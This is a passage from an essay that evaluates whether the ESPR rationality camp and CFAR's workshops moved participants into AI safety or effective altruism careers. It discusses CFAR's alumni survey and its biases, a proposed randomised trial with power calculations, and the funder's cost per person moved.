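Some of these changes were modest or had not yet produced results. Giving an extra $5,000 to effective charities because of CFAR was enough to qualify, and donations were the main contribution of 32 of the 159. Another 28 had taken concrete steps towards a career in technical AI safety but had no job in the field and no record of relevant work. A further 13 qualified mainly by working for CFAR, ESPR or SPARC, which is the only way ESPR appears in the results. Counting that work as a success is somewhat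 circular, since a programme can raise its own score by hiring its own alumni.

Among alumni who had been part of the EA or rationalist community before attending, 32% had an increase in expected impact, compared with 14% of the rest. Most of the 159 alumni with an increase still seem to have been newcomers, even though the gap between the rates appears to support the sceptic. If both rates cover all 894 alumni, a total of 159 means that about 190 people were involved beforehand. About 60 of them had an increase, as did about 100 people with no recorded involvement.

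CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews and wrote profiles of 22, of whom 12 did direct work on AI safety. All 12 knew about AI safety before they came to CFAR, and for eight of them it was already a major focus.

The camp may still have changed what alumni did about ideas they already knew. In an example published by CFAR, a doctoral student had already collaborated with MIRI on research but felt unable to leave her degree for a full-time job there. After a workshop in 2013, she talked to a CFAR staff member, worked out what bothered her about leaving, and realised that she could fix it. She then became an important researcher at MIRI. A sceptic who checked only for prior exposure would have concluded that she was going to work there anyway.

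The interviews also show how far a list of impressive alumni can mislead. CFAR approached 29 people whose paths it might plausibly have affected. Two didn't reply or didn't want a profile. Even so, CFAR dropped five of the remaining 27, nearly a fifth, because it didn't seem to have affected their paths much.

CFAR's interviewers worded their question fairly carefully, asking what "counterfactual you" would be doing in a world without CFAR. Polite people tend to say yes if asked whether CFAR helped them, but when asked about their counterfactual self, they will want to say that this self is doing valuable things too, which counteracts the urge to flatter CFAR. People still have to guess what they would have done without CFAR.

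Roughly half the alumni did not fill in the survey, and CFAR recorded no increase for about a quarter of those who did because it had too little information. The true share could therefore be higher than 18%. CFAR's effect could also be smaller than reported, because respondents may have given it too much credit and the interviews would tend to miss anyone who had left valuable work because of its influence.

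Among respondents with an increase, 35% had volunteered for CFAR or come back for alumni workshops since April 2015, compared with 7% of the other respondents. ESPR's returning counsellors resemble the people who volunteered or came back. But CFAR pointed out that people who are especially excited about EA and rationality may both come back more often and do more afterwards, so coming back need not be the cause.

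CFAR also estimated that its special programmes on AI raised participants' impact about 3.3 times as much as its ordinary workshops, though people who sign up for a workshop on AI probably care about AI already, which weakens the comparison. If AI programmes have the same advantage with teenagers, PAIR is a more likely route into AI safety than ESPR. The 2018 ESPR camp included a panel on risks from AI, but Sempere estimates in *On an RCT for ESPR* that EA and existential risk together made up only about 10% of conversations there.

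Research on charitable giving suggests caution about both self-reported impact and sceptics' objections to it. *Rethink Priorities webinar measuring counterfactual impact*, an event announcement on the EA Forum, describes a report on 22 organisations that ask donors what they would have given otherwise. Among organisations with roughly similar surveys, about 60% of the difference between their estimates came from their methods rather than their donors. The report also challenges the assumption that donors from the EA community would have given anyway. Sceptics make the same assumption about students with prior exposure, although donating is a much smaller decision than choosing a career.

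### The trial that Sempere designed

A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems, because a lottery should leave both groups with about the same prior exposure, ability and ambition. Sempere worked on such a trial in 2018, and *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup* is an unfinished draft from that October. Sempere wants to be surer of the conclusions and asks readers not to distribute the draft or base decisions on it until then, so its criticisms of CFAR deserve little weight. The design still shows what a trial would involve, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Sempere does not seem to have published a finished version, and neither Sempere nor ESPR has published any results, even after the 2019 grant.

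In the more ambitious version, ESPR would find 90 excellent applicants a year, admit 30 by lottery and follow the other 60 as a control group. Both groups would fill in surveys for several years. Sempere's *Power calculations* estimates the smallest effect that such a trial would have a 90% chance of detecting. The table gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. An effect of 0.5 would lift an average student above about 69% of the control group, and an effect of 0.2 above about 58%.

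| Years of the trial | 20 students and 20 controls a year | 30 students and 60 controls a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.36 |

So even the larger trial would miss small effects after four years. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take 526 people in each group, or between 17 and 18 camps of 30. Small effects are quite plausible. *On an RCT for ESPR* reports that an earlier CFAR study found life satisfaction had risen by 0.17 standard deviations among people who attended CFAR's workshops.

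Sempere's figures apply to scores on a survey. Entering AI safety is a yes-or-no outcome, and needs a different calculation. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 5% of promising applicants would go into AI safety without the camp and 15% would do so after attending. That would be a very large effect, equal to three additional people from every camp of 30. Suppose also that the organisers accept an 80% chance of detecting it, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the camp does nothing. The number of people needed in each group is roughly:

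(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen error rates, the middle bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last bracket is the size of the effect. A slightly more exact formula gives 140 people per group. The organisers would have to fill nearly five camps of 30 and turn away another 140 equally good applicants. If the camp only doubled the rate, from 5% to 10%, each group would need about 435 people, or more than 14 camps.

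ESPR could run five camps in less than five years. It once scheduled two in a single year, according to *Rationality camps in Oxford for 16-20 yo apply by June 12th*. Waiting for careers to develop would take longer than running the camps.

The organisers would also have to turn away people they badly wanted. On average, one of the two most promising applicants each year would end up in the control group, and *ESPR-Evaluation Writeup* predicts "great resentment" among the staff if someone imposed this on them. Sempere considered a version in which ESPR admits its 20 favourites and holds a lottery among the next 20. That would please the staff, but with only ten people in each group every year, the experiment would take far too long.

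ESPR would have to reach about four times as many people to keep its standards up while rejecting two-thirds of its best applicants. Sempere suggested writing to prestigious schools and asking past participants to nominate friends.

Rejected applicants in the control group might apply again the next year, and ESPR would have to refuse them again and keep them out of SPARC, or lose some of its most promising controls. Some would also read the books they had heard about while applying. The trial would then compare attendees with non-attendees who were also interested in rationality, and could understate the camp's effect on someone who would otherwise never hear of these ideas.

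Sempere first planned to encourage people to complete the surveys by giving money to a malaria charity for each response, but realised this would appeal most to the most altruistic people and so distort the results. Cash would be safer, and would cost between $2,400 and $14,400 over the whole trial. The camp cost more than $150,000 each time it ran, or about $5,000 per student.

In *On an RCT for ESPR*, Sempere mentions another design, in which the organisers randomly admit people to either this year's camp or the next. Staff might object less to this because everyone gets a place eventually. But the comparison lasts only until the second group attends, which is much too soon to measure career changes, though it allows time to measure changes in attitudes.

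A trial is still possible. Aparicio Fenoll, Coda Moscarola and Zaccagni randomised places at a mathematics camp for gifted high-school students and measured the short-run effects, including those on career intentions. ESPR could run a similar trial and learn within a year or two whether the camp changes what students plan to do, though students' plans at 17 only weakly predict their jobs ten years later.

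A cheaper approach would be to use old applications to compare people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out. This could work, since Shen suspected from experience of admissions that the 20th-best candidate might not have differed much from the 50th. But only the first three camps are old enough, and they had about 80 students in total. A study comparing those students with 80 rejected applicants could reliably detect an effect only if the camp raised the rate of entering AI safety from 5% to at least nearly 20%.

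Others in the EA movement have tried studies on this scale, with mixed results. *Case control survey of EAGx attendees* compared people who had been to regional EA conferences with people who had not and found no change in behaviour, but a commenter thought the survey was very likely too small to detect one. Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* followed people who had one-to-one careers calls or took an online course, and found tentative signs of a benefit. A small study of ESPR might be just as hard to interpret.

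### What each changed path would cost

Whether ESPR was a good use of a funder's money depends heavily on how many people entered AI safety or EA because of the camp, which nobody has measured. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant came to $170,000 for each camp.

| People moved | Cost per person moved |
|---|---|
| Six | About $28,000 |
| Two | $85,000 |
| None | No meaningful figure, since $170,000 moved nobody |

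Shen estimates that six students gained a lot in EA or rationalist terms. Six is a generous estimate of how many paths the camp changed, because a student can gain a lot from a camp and still choose an unrelated career. The number would be two if four of the six had prior exposure and would have joined anyway, while the two newcomers joined because of the camp. It would be zero if the newcomers instead lost interest at university. Every row is compatible with the same six students being just as enthusiastic at the end of the camp.

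The table also leaves out people who joined the field sooner because of the camp. Suppose all six would have entered anyway, but friends and advice from the camp brought each one in two years earlier. The camp would have moved nobody in the sense used above, but it would have added 12 years of work at about $14,000 per added year.
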